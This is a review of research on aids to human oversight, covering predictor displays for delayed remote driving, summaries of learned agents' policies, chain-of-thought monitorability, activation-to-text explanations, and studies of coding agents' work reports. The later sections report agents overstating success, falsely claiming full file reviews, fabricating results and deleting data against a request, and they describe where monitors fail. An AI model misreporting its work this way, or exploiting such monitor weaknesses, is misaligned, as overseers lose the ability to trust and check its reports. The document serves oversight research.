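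Two differences may explain why prediction helped the truck drivers but not these students. The truck travelled more than 11 metres during the delay and the car only about 1.5, so the students' display had far less missing movement to fill in. (Prakash found a benefit over less than half a metre, but with only five people.) The students also had to make different decisions. A driver deciding whether to let a pedestrian cross needs to know what the pedestrian will do, but the display predicted only the car. An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent has a similar problem, because that decision often depends on more than the agent's next few movements.

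### Path, timing and worst case

All of these displays showed a vehicle's expected position. Cardinaels and colleagues compared that kind of information with two other kinds. They asked 24 people with no experience of remote robots to drive a simulated robot across lunar terrain, with a constant delay of 2.56 seconds. Each person used four displays, in an order that varied between participants. With each display, participants had up to 90 seconds to practise and 300 seconds to reach a target that was out of sight at the start.

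- **Video only.** The driver saw the delayed camera picture.
- **Command timing.** Four bars under the picture stood for the four arrow keys. Each key press appeared as a green block that moved along its bar and reached the end when its effect became visible in the video.
- **Predicted path.** Three lines on the ground, one for each side's wheels and one for the centre, showed where the commands already sent would take the robot if nothing disturbed it.
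- **Worst-case envelope.** A shaded cone around the same path showed the furthest the robot could stray because of slipping wheels, uneven motors, slopes and similar disturbances.

The researchers counted a pause, the sign of move-and-wait driving, whenever a driver sent no commands for at least 2.56 seconds. Drivers rated mental demand from 0 to 20.

| | Video only | Timing | Path | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
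| Mean time | 198.5 s | 204.2 s | 138.3 s | 184.8 s |
| Mean number of pauses | 7.8 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Mean mental demand | 13.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Drivers who ran out of time | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

People were significantly faster with the path than with any other display, and the other three did not differ reliably in speed. People also paused less often with the path than with video alone or the timing bars. Mental demand was lowest with the path and next lowest with the envelope. The researchers recorded 300 seconds for anyone who ran out of time, so the averages for the three slower displays are slightly too low.

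Fewer pauses explain only part of the time saved. Across all the drives, a drive took about 4 seconds longer for each extra pause. Drivers paused about four fewer times with the path than with video alone, which accounts for roughly 16 of the 60 seconds saved. Most of the rest probably came from better driving between pauses, with fewer mistakes to correct.

The timing bars accurately showed when the robot would start and stop turning, but drivers still had to work out which way it would then face. One participant used the practice run to measure how far the robot moved for a full bar. Others said that tracking their key presses took attention they needed for the terrain. With video alone, one person imagined a "ghost car" driving ahead of the robot, a mental version of a predictor display.

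### Why a path that ignored slip still helped

The robot could turn at up to 0.3 radians per second, or about 44 degrees during the delay. A driver with only the video had to estimate this turn unaided. The predicted path left the driver with a small error, which they could correct when the next pictures arrived. If slip reduced the turn by a tenth (an illustrative figure), that error would be about 4 degrees.

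The experiment also kept the prediction error small. Each prediction started from the robot's exact position, which the simulator supplied, so error built up for at most 2.56 seconds. The researchers matched the disturbances to ordinary rough ground and limited them to keep the comparison between displays fair. On a steep slope of loose soil, the same idealised path might mislead a driver badly.

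The path also suited the decision the driver had to make. To steer between two rocks, a driver could hold the key until the path pointed through the gap, then let go.

The envelope contained the same prediction, which probably explains why it lowered mental demand. Drivers could see roughly where the robot was going without having to imagine it. But they needed a single direction to steer, and the envelope covered a wide area. One participant eventually looked mainly at a point in the middle, in effect using the envelope as a path.

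A worst-case boundary also doesn't show how likely a collision is. If its edge touches a rock, the robot might hit that rock in one drive out of three or in one out of ten thousand. Drivers will make unnecessary detours if they avoid every possible collision, but they gain nothing from the edges if they ignore them. The average time was 14 seconds shorter with the envelope than with video alone, but with 24 people the difference could be chance. A larger trial might find a real benefit.

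The envelope might suit an overseer better than a driver. Someone who supervises a self-driving rover needs to know whether it could reach a rock before a stop command takes effect, but does not need a line to steer by. One participant said the envelope let them see whether the robot would hit a rock. Nobody has compared the displays for this task.

### Making the prediction wrong on purpose

The trial could not show how much harm a wrong prediction does. Cardinaels and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately, because cliffs and barriers kept the robot close to its route. A driver who followed a misleading line into a barrier lost a few seconds, whereas a real rover might drive off a cliff. The ground was also the same on every drive, and nothing else moved on it.

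Real systems would have to estimate the robot's position and cope with a changing delay. The researchers suggest treating the delay as if it were always the longest one observed. This keeps the timing predictable, but the driver always works with that longest delay, and the method fails if a message takes even longer.

Experimenters could measure the harm by shifting the displayed path by known amounts while leaving the robot unchanged, then counting collisions and recording how long drivers take to notice the shift. No published driving experiment appears to have done this, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

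Hall describes a 1966 experiment in which Bernotat and Widlok varied the quality of a prediction for skilled operators controlling a system that was hard to keep steady, with no transmission delay. The predictor extended the system's recent motion using simpler or more complex formulas. Even the crude predictions reduced tracking errors compared with no prediction, though the benefit depended on the formula and how far ahead it predicted.

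Hall's own underwater experiment, with 18 people, varied the mismatch by using three controllers, some more sophisticated than others. Hall expected the better controllers to help because operators could trust the display more, but under delay the display helped even when the controller was inaccurate. Hall left it to later research to test larger errors and find the point at which operators stop trusting the display.

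Cardinaels and colleagues propose that a display should shorten its predicted path, or fade the less reliable part, as confidence falls. The software could estimate confidence by comparing earlier predictions with the robot's later position reports, and by using sensor readings of slope and roughness. On soft soil, the driver would see the path shorten as the robot began to fall behind its predicted positions. The display would not warn of the first patch of soft soil if its sensor readings matched those of firm ground, because the earlier predictions would have been right until the robot reached it.

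## Policy summaries and reasoning traces as pictures of a learned agent, 2018 to 2026

Unlike the vehicles in the driving trials, a learned agent chooses its own actions, so an overseer has to predict those choices to know when to watch it closely. Researchers have tried to help by showing people a small sample of an agent's behaviour or, for language models, text about how the model reached its answer. These experiments study oversight rather than remote control. Most test whether people can predict or judge an agent, and none test whether anyone stops it in time.

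### Choosing which moments to show

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might meet. Nobody can check every state, and recordings of the agent take a long time to watch. Amir and Amir (2018) note in *HIGHLIGHTS* that a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour. A policy summary is a small selection of states, with the agent's action in each, meant to let a person predict what the agent will do in other states.

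Amir and Amir's method selects states in which the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's own estimates, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a self-driving car loses one point for every minute until it arrives. On a city street, turning now is worth −20 and turning at the next corner is worth −21, so the importance is the difference, 1. At a motorway exit, leaving is worth −20 and driving past is worth −45, so the importance is 25. A summary that can show only one moment will show the exit.

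In the experiments, the software ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. When a new state was more important than the least important one saved, the software replaced the saved state's clip with one showing the new state. The most important moments in a game are often similar, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, instead compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary. This leaves room for less important moments of a different kind.

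Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score can fail when an agent has many possible actions, because some are so bad that the agent would never take them. If the car could also drive off the road, at a value of −1,000, the street and the exit would both have an importance of 980, so the score would no longer rank the exit higher.

The score also depends on what the agent has learned, so the agent influences what the overseer sees, as with a work report. If the car has wrongly learned that missing the exit adds only two minutes to the trip, the exit scores 2 and may be left out of the summary. The overseer may then miss a state in which the agent's knowledge is poor.

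### What people learned from the clips

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched clips of two agents, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better player.

The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with clips from the start of play, which is what people would see if they watched an agent until they ran out of time. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with random ones. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early, and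 people mistook this for poor play.

The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people, it was significant for all three. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the original method only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that confidence is a poor guide to how well people chose because viewers do not know what a summary has left out.

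A selection of important moments also doesn't show how often they occur. Some participants judged the weakest agent by a clip in which the ghosts caught it. That clip was useful for comparing players, but an overseer deciding how closely to watch the agent would need to know whether it gets caught in every game or in one in fifty.

Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents may behave alike in their most important states, and so have similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that separate summaries of agents working together can also mislead, because each agent's most likely behaviour may not be part of the group's most likely behaviour. For example, two robots might each go to shelf A 60% of the time but both go there only 20% of the time.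 Separate summaries, though accurate, would suggest that the robots usually meet there.

### When the reader generalises differently

A summary's usefulness also depends on how its reader predicts the agent's behavior in situations the summary doesn't show. If a clip shows an agent moving left onto a blue square, one reader may conclude that the agent heads for blue squares, and expect it to move right when the nearest blue square is on the right. Another may look for the clip most like the new situation and expect the agent to repeat the action shown there.

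The first reader's approach resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. The second reader's approach resembles imitation learning, in which a program copies the action taken in similar states. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) presents a summary method for each approach. In simulations, a program usually reconstructed the agent's policy best from a summary designed for the approach it used.

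They then asked 147 people to study one summary and predict the agent's action in nine states the summary did not show. Some predicted which of two drugs, if any, an agent would give a patient with certain blood-test results. The task simulated HIV treatment, but the researchers disguised the names. Others predicted how an agent would move across a grid of coloured squares.

In the medical task, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar examples. People who saw the summary designed for imitation predicted 45% of the actions correctly. Those who saw the other summary, which was based on the wrong assumption about how people generalise, predicted 33% correctly. Random guessing would get 25%, so the second summary gave less than half the improvement over guessing that the first did.

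In the grid task, participants got 38% right with one type of summary and 37% with the other, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would have given 20%. How participants approached the task seemed to matter more. Those who described inferring the agent's goals got 66% right, while those who described copying similar examples got 27%. These two figures come from only 31 people, because most descriptions were too vague to classify. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered.

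All the clips were accurate, so these errors came from the readers' own models of the agent. People were wrong more often than right even with the better medical summary. Designers can find such problems by asking people to predict actions that a summary does not show. Asking whether the summary seems clear would miss them.

### What the overseer of a language model reads

A language model can produce almost any text as its next action, so a score based on the worst possible action is of little use. But the model's output is already in words, and many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An overseer might therefore read one of these:

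- The raw chain of thought, which is the text the model generates before its final answer. It is also called a reasoning trace.
- A provider's summary of that text, which may shorten or filter it.
- An explanation written for the user, which may appear with the answer or in a report.
- Text that another model produces from the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

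Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often draw conclusions as if faithfulness and monitorability were interchangeable. A provider may release a summary instead of the raw reasoning text, and the summary can remove signs of hesitation and self-correction or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

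A model might write that a file looks unused, that a monthly script might still need it, and that it will assume the script does not. A summary might include only that the model identified an unused file, while an overseer who read the raw text would know to check the script. Li and colleagues experimented only with raw text and activations, so they did not measure how often summaries lose such details. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw chain of thought, but a user of a commercial service has to find out whether the screen shows the raw text or a summary.

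### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a particular reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are looking for. A chain of thought can have either property without the other. For example, a model might write that it deleted a file to save space when something else determined the choice. That explanation is unfaithful, but an overseer looking for deletions would still catch the deletion. A faithful account of a complicated proof, on the other hand, may be too hard for the overseer to check.

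Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could judge a model's analyses of security flaws in code. Their monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4. The jury received the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect.

The jury correctly judged 42% of 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model. Rating every analysis as correct would have been right for 53%. Across three models, the jury caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. One analysis included the claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this, but two human experts rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character.

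The researchers also looked for signs that the written reasoning reflected the model's computation. When they removed an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so the evidence that the reasoning was faithful is weaker than the evidence that the jury failed despite having good information. Li and colleagues accept that newer models may make better monitors.

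Their second experiment had the opposite outcome. They gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with a false hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option, and it chose that option in many cases. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test. However, the monitor also had the correct answers, and a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the chain of thought may have added nothing.

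Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model that controlled the hint's effect also failed. Most of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but the researchers could not establish whether these mentions reflected how the hint influenced the answer. An overseer could flag the wrong answers in this test without knowing how the model reached them.

### What happens when reasoning gets shorter

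Long chains of thought are slow and expensive to generate, so developers train models to write shorter ones. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects faithfulness and monitorability in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of the three training methods cut off responses at a fixed length, another gave the model a target length, and the third rewarded correct answers that were shorter than other attempts at the same problem. With different length targets, this gave 15 combinations.

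They measured faithfulness in much the same way that Lage and colleagues tested policy summaries. A group of other language models saw a question and the original model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, with and without its chain of thought. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

faithfulness score = (accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

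If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. One method shortened Olmo3-7B's chains of thought by about 70% and lowered its score from 38% to 21%. Another shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 65% but raised its score from 30% to 33%, so shorter text is not always less useful to a reader.

Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good the explanation. In a task about diabetes, Olmo3-7B originally answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After one version of the training, it answered yes for 91% of patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its chains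 of thought still named glucose as the main factor, but readers could no longer rely on this to predict the answer.

This measure of faithfulness is therefore broader than Li and colleagues' definition. A lower score can mean that the text describes the computation less accurately, or that the next decision will be less like the last one. Either is a problem for an overseer who reads a few examples and then lets a model work unattended.

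To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked a language model to detect, from the chain of thought alone, whether something had influenced the answer. The score, which is 1 at best, combines how well this monitor catches real influences and how well it avoids false alarms. When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with chains of thought up to 70% shorter, since a model needs only a sentence to mention the user's views.

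The result was less reassuring for medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but under the shortest length target they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Some shortened chains of thought left out the remark. Others mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model seemed to have reached on medical grounds, which gave the monitor little evidence that the remark had influenced the answer.

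The loss of monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning trace than on the trace's final length. A developer who sets the same minimum length for every model could therefore miss the problem, and should instead compare each model's monitorability before and after training. The researchers tested small models on short questions, not agents carrying out long tasks. They also cite earlier work in which penalising a model for revealing bad intentions taught it to hide them while continuing the bad behaviour.

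### Turning activations into text

A model's activations could in principle reveal something that it leaves out of its chain of thought, but they are long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's method for translating activations into English. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. The two are trained together so that the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

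Anthropic's researchers have used such descriptions to inspect models before release. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions helped find cases where the model appeared to reason about how someone would grade its work. Neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading, so someone reading only the conversation would have had no reason to suspect this.

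But the descriptions also contain much invented detail. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked them against the text the original model had been reading. In another test, a language model used only the description to pick the text's real continuation from ten options.

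| Model described | Claims the text contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

In one case, the text gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three invented names for him. A description can be both useful and unreliable partly because training can reward invented names, which still indicate to the reconstructor that the passage concerns a person's name.

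According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. Lek and colleagues found the same when they repeated the training on three models, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. They cite Zhang and Turner, whose autoencoders reconstructed activations about equally well after starting from very different kinds of description, although some of their descriptions were much less plausible than others. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

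The percentages in the table only approximate error rates, because a model may be processing something that its text does not mention. The remark about grading, for example, would count as unsupported, even though it was what the auditors wanted to find. Similarly, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody has an independent record of the computation to check them against.

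*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions can separate true claims from similar false ones, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. In all 320 comparisons with a description from a different conversation, the correct description matched its activation better. But when the rival description differed by a single false claim, the correct one was the better match in only 60% of 35 comparisons. Chance would give 50%, and with so few comparisons the difference could be luck.

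A description might reliably show that a conversation is about booking a train but not whether the train goes to Paris or Lyon. An overseer could find the destination by reading the conversation, but could not check a claim about what the model plans to do next in the same way. Denamganaï did not test claims of that kind.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. Vague descriptions contain fewer mistakes but give an overseer less to investigate.

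The researchers also tried to catch a model inventing results. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a fact or status without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations revealed the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". The test's results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method.

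Describing every activation in a long record would cost too much, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text. Averaging made invented results easier to detect, but detection fell once the stretch was longer than the invented passage. An auditor who averages over long stretches to save money could therefore miss a short fabrication.

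## How accurately AI agents report their own work, 2026

Someone who gives an AI agent a long task usually sees the agent's work report, but not its activations or full chain of thought. In 2026, researchers compared such reports with records of what the agents had done, and tested software that automates the comparison. Most of the evidence concerns agents that write or review code.

### Why the report becomes the main source

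A developer who leaves an agent to work alone can often read the trace afterwards, but reading hundreds of tool calls would use up much of the time the agent saved. The developer therefore often relies on the agent's report to decide what to check, accept or publish.

Other agents rely on these reports too, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. An agent that resumes a long job in a new session learns what has been done from notes from the previous session. When an agent divides a job among subagents, each subagent does one part and sends back a short summary of its work.

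An error in an agent's notes can pass to whoever reads them next. In one session, an agent added four to-do files to a folder that already held six, then reported 14 pending items. It also wrote the wrong total in a project status file. When the user asked how 6 had become 14, the agent recounted and corrected the file. Without that question, a later session could have started from the wrong number.

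Errors can also pass from a subagent to the main agent and then to the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues expect errors to spread along both routes but did not measure how often they do.

### False and unsupported claims in real sessions

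In another session, a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them at start-up and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the table-creation routine only after the user complained. The routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block began with one.

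Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or fall short of supporting it. An unfaithful claim can therefore turn out to be true. To find examples, they searched SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They were able to classify 339 claims:

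| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and promised the user all the findings, but the page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent stated that a tool prints no completion message in trial mode, and the user produced a trial run that contained one |
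| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims have more than one problem.

Many of these agents had done real work and had evidence of it. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The request it was meant to update stayed the same. An overseer who checked the tests would have found that they passed. To catch the error, the overseer would also have had to check whether the evidence concerned the right version, in the right place, under the conditions that mattered.

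The 69.3% figure is based on errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users soon discover overstated success when the program still fails, but they may never question a wrong explanation of something that works. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

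To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each, whether or not anyone had complained. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They did not count a claim as unfaithful if they could not settle it from the records, so the true share in the sample may be higher. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to log their work, and the share may differ in company projects.

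### Measuring false claims without judging intent

An overseer usually cannot tell why a report is false. Smyth and colleagues avoided the question by testing claims that a log can settle. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files and reports how it scoped the review. The five tasks include a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The benchmark scores each review as follows:

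1. Software identifies lines of text that occur in only one file.
2. It searches everything the agent's tools returned, including results that went to subagents. If even one of a file's unique lines appears, the file counts as opened.
3. If the agent left any file unopened, a language model compares the agent's report with the list of unopened files. It decides whether the report falsely claims a full review, fails to mention the gap, or admits it.

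Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or fails to mention that the review was incomplete. An agent that writes "I read every file" after opening half of them has made a false claim, whatever its reason. Applying this definition still requires judgement about what the report means. The researchers used a model to make that judgement, and when it assessed each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91% of cases.

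In 1,140 runs across 12 models, agents reviewing collections of files left at least one file unopened 67.9% of the time. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because they either falsely claimed to cover every file (52.8%) or did not mention that the review was incomplete (27.5%). The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Every collection was small enough for the eight commercial models to process at once, so a lack of space does not explain why those models left files unopened.

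In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. Unlike the first report, which contains a false statement, the second misleads by omission, so checking each statement separately would not reveal that the agent had left modules unopened.

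The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. The table shows how often agents failed to report them.

| Review and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

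Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file (58.2% against 32.4%), mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed defects most often, probably in part because many were reviewing the proofs, where the errors were hard to spot. But a person who reads such an admission knows that more checking is needed, while a false claim of full coverage gives them a reason to stop checking.

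An agent can open every file and still miss a defect. A file counted as opened if the agent read just one line, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the text. Some agents that did read a faulty proof reported the argument they expected to find, restating the wrong step in its correct form, and certified the proof.

It is tempting to compare the 80.4% with Yang and colleagues' 37.24% and conclude that agents mislead people twice as often in the benchmark as in real work. But 37.24% is a share of all sampled reports, whereas 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews only. Across all OverclaimBench runs, 55% of reports were misleading. That figure is not comparable either, for these reasons:

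- Smyth and colleagues count silence about unread files, while Yang and colleagues count only statements.
- OverclaimBench checks claims about which files an agent read. Yang and colleagues checked claims of every kind.
- Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

They also tested whether dividing the work would help, using six models in 600 runs that required subagents and 600 that forbade them. With subagents, the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so agents were no more open about what they had skipped. The total number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183, because more reviews were complete.

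Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, because people and automated graders may rate a confident report higher than one that mentions a gap. They did not test this explanation.

### Checking each claim against the records

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims in a report before anyone relies on it. It gives the language model GPT-6 Astra the report and the part of the trace that came before it. The model picks out each claim that the records could confirm or contradict, then looks for evidence. It uses the four kinds of problem in the researchers' classification to decide what to check, such as whether a test covered the version named in the report. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and its reasons.

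For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

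An F1 score combines the first two measures and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, so the average overstates how well it finds unfaithful claims. The published rates imply that it missed 63 of 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 42 of 1,872 faithful ones. The simple request missed 195 and wrongly flagged 78.

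In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector was also too strict in one case, flagging a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because that kind of installation normally creates the file.

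The comparison does not show how much the classification contributed, because FaithDetector also had more detailed instructions. The researchers add that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. A detector that checks claims also has little to check when a report leaves something out.

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents' reports state what each piece of evidence establishes and what remains unchecked. One agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, and assured the user that it would start normally. It froze on the user's next attempt. A better report would have said that this test succeeded but that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program. The researchers have not tested whether people make better decisions with reports like this. They also warn that if developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, agents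 may learn to report less.

### Linking an agent's behaviour to its sources

To find something a report leaves out, a monitor has to start from the agent's records. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, present the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organises those records for a language model to review. For a trace, ordinary software with no language model builds the graph:

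1. It divides the trace into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call together with its result, and keeps a label that points to its place in the trace.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. Each behaviour links a user's demand to the actions the agent took and the response it gave.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task and links related tasks, for example when one refers to another.

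Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old sessions but keep the saved data. The agent deletes both and replies that the clean-up is complete. In the trace, dozens of other steps might separate the request from the deletion. The graph puts the request, the deletion and the reply together, and the labels let an overseer look up the original text of each. A language model then uses the graph to select which of the agent's choices the user should know about.

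For code, the software groups the conditions, operations and results that belong together, and links functions that call or supply data to one another.

Sun and colleagues tested the graph on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three parts of 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, they removed requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to find behaviour that the remaining text did not specify. In SilentSwap, they changed each program in five ways that contradicted its documentation but did not break its existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions that stop just before a user objected, and the monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

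Eight models acted as monitors, working from either the original material or the graph. The graph improved most scores. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the monitor had to do | Model | Original material | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate changed code (SilentSwap) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.417 | 0.623 |
| Explain the changes (SilentSwap) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.598 | 0.598 |
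| Find missing requirements (SpecGAP) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| Cite relevant evidence (FeedbackTrace) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Cite relevant evidence (FeedbackTrace) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| Identify the decision (FeedbackTrace) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 |

With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra found relevant evidence more often but was no better at identifying the decision that mattered. An analysis of three models' failures on FeedbackTrace with the graph found that, in every case, the model had already received the necessary evidence. Organising the evidence better cannot fix those failures unless it also helps the model interpret that evidence.

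### From an alert to a person's decision

A monitor that raises too many alerts wastes people's attention, so Sun and colleagues also tested three models on equal numbers of sessions with and without a decision worth raising. On FeedbackTrace, the graph helped GLM-5.3 detect 54% of such decisions instead of 46%, and cut its false alarms from 36% to 16% of the sessions with nothing to raise. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 94% with the graph but raised false alarms in 84% of the sessions with nothing to raise.

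Real sessions may contain far fewer decisions worth raising. If 50 in every 1,000 sessions had one, then at the same rates GLM-5.3 with the graph would detect 27 of them and raise 152 false alarms. Only about one alert in seven would be justified, and an overseer might soon start to dismiss the alerts.

The researchers also built the graph into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan did not say whether accuracy or recall (the share of real cases the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the added review, Codex chose accuracy and explained the choice only afterwards. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, while recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the review, Codex asked the user before choosing. Codex did each task once with the review and once without, so chance could explain some of the differences.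 The review also came with prompts and checklists, which may have helped as much as the graph.

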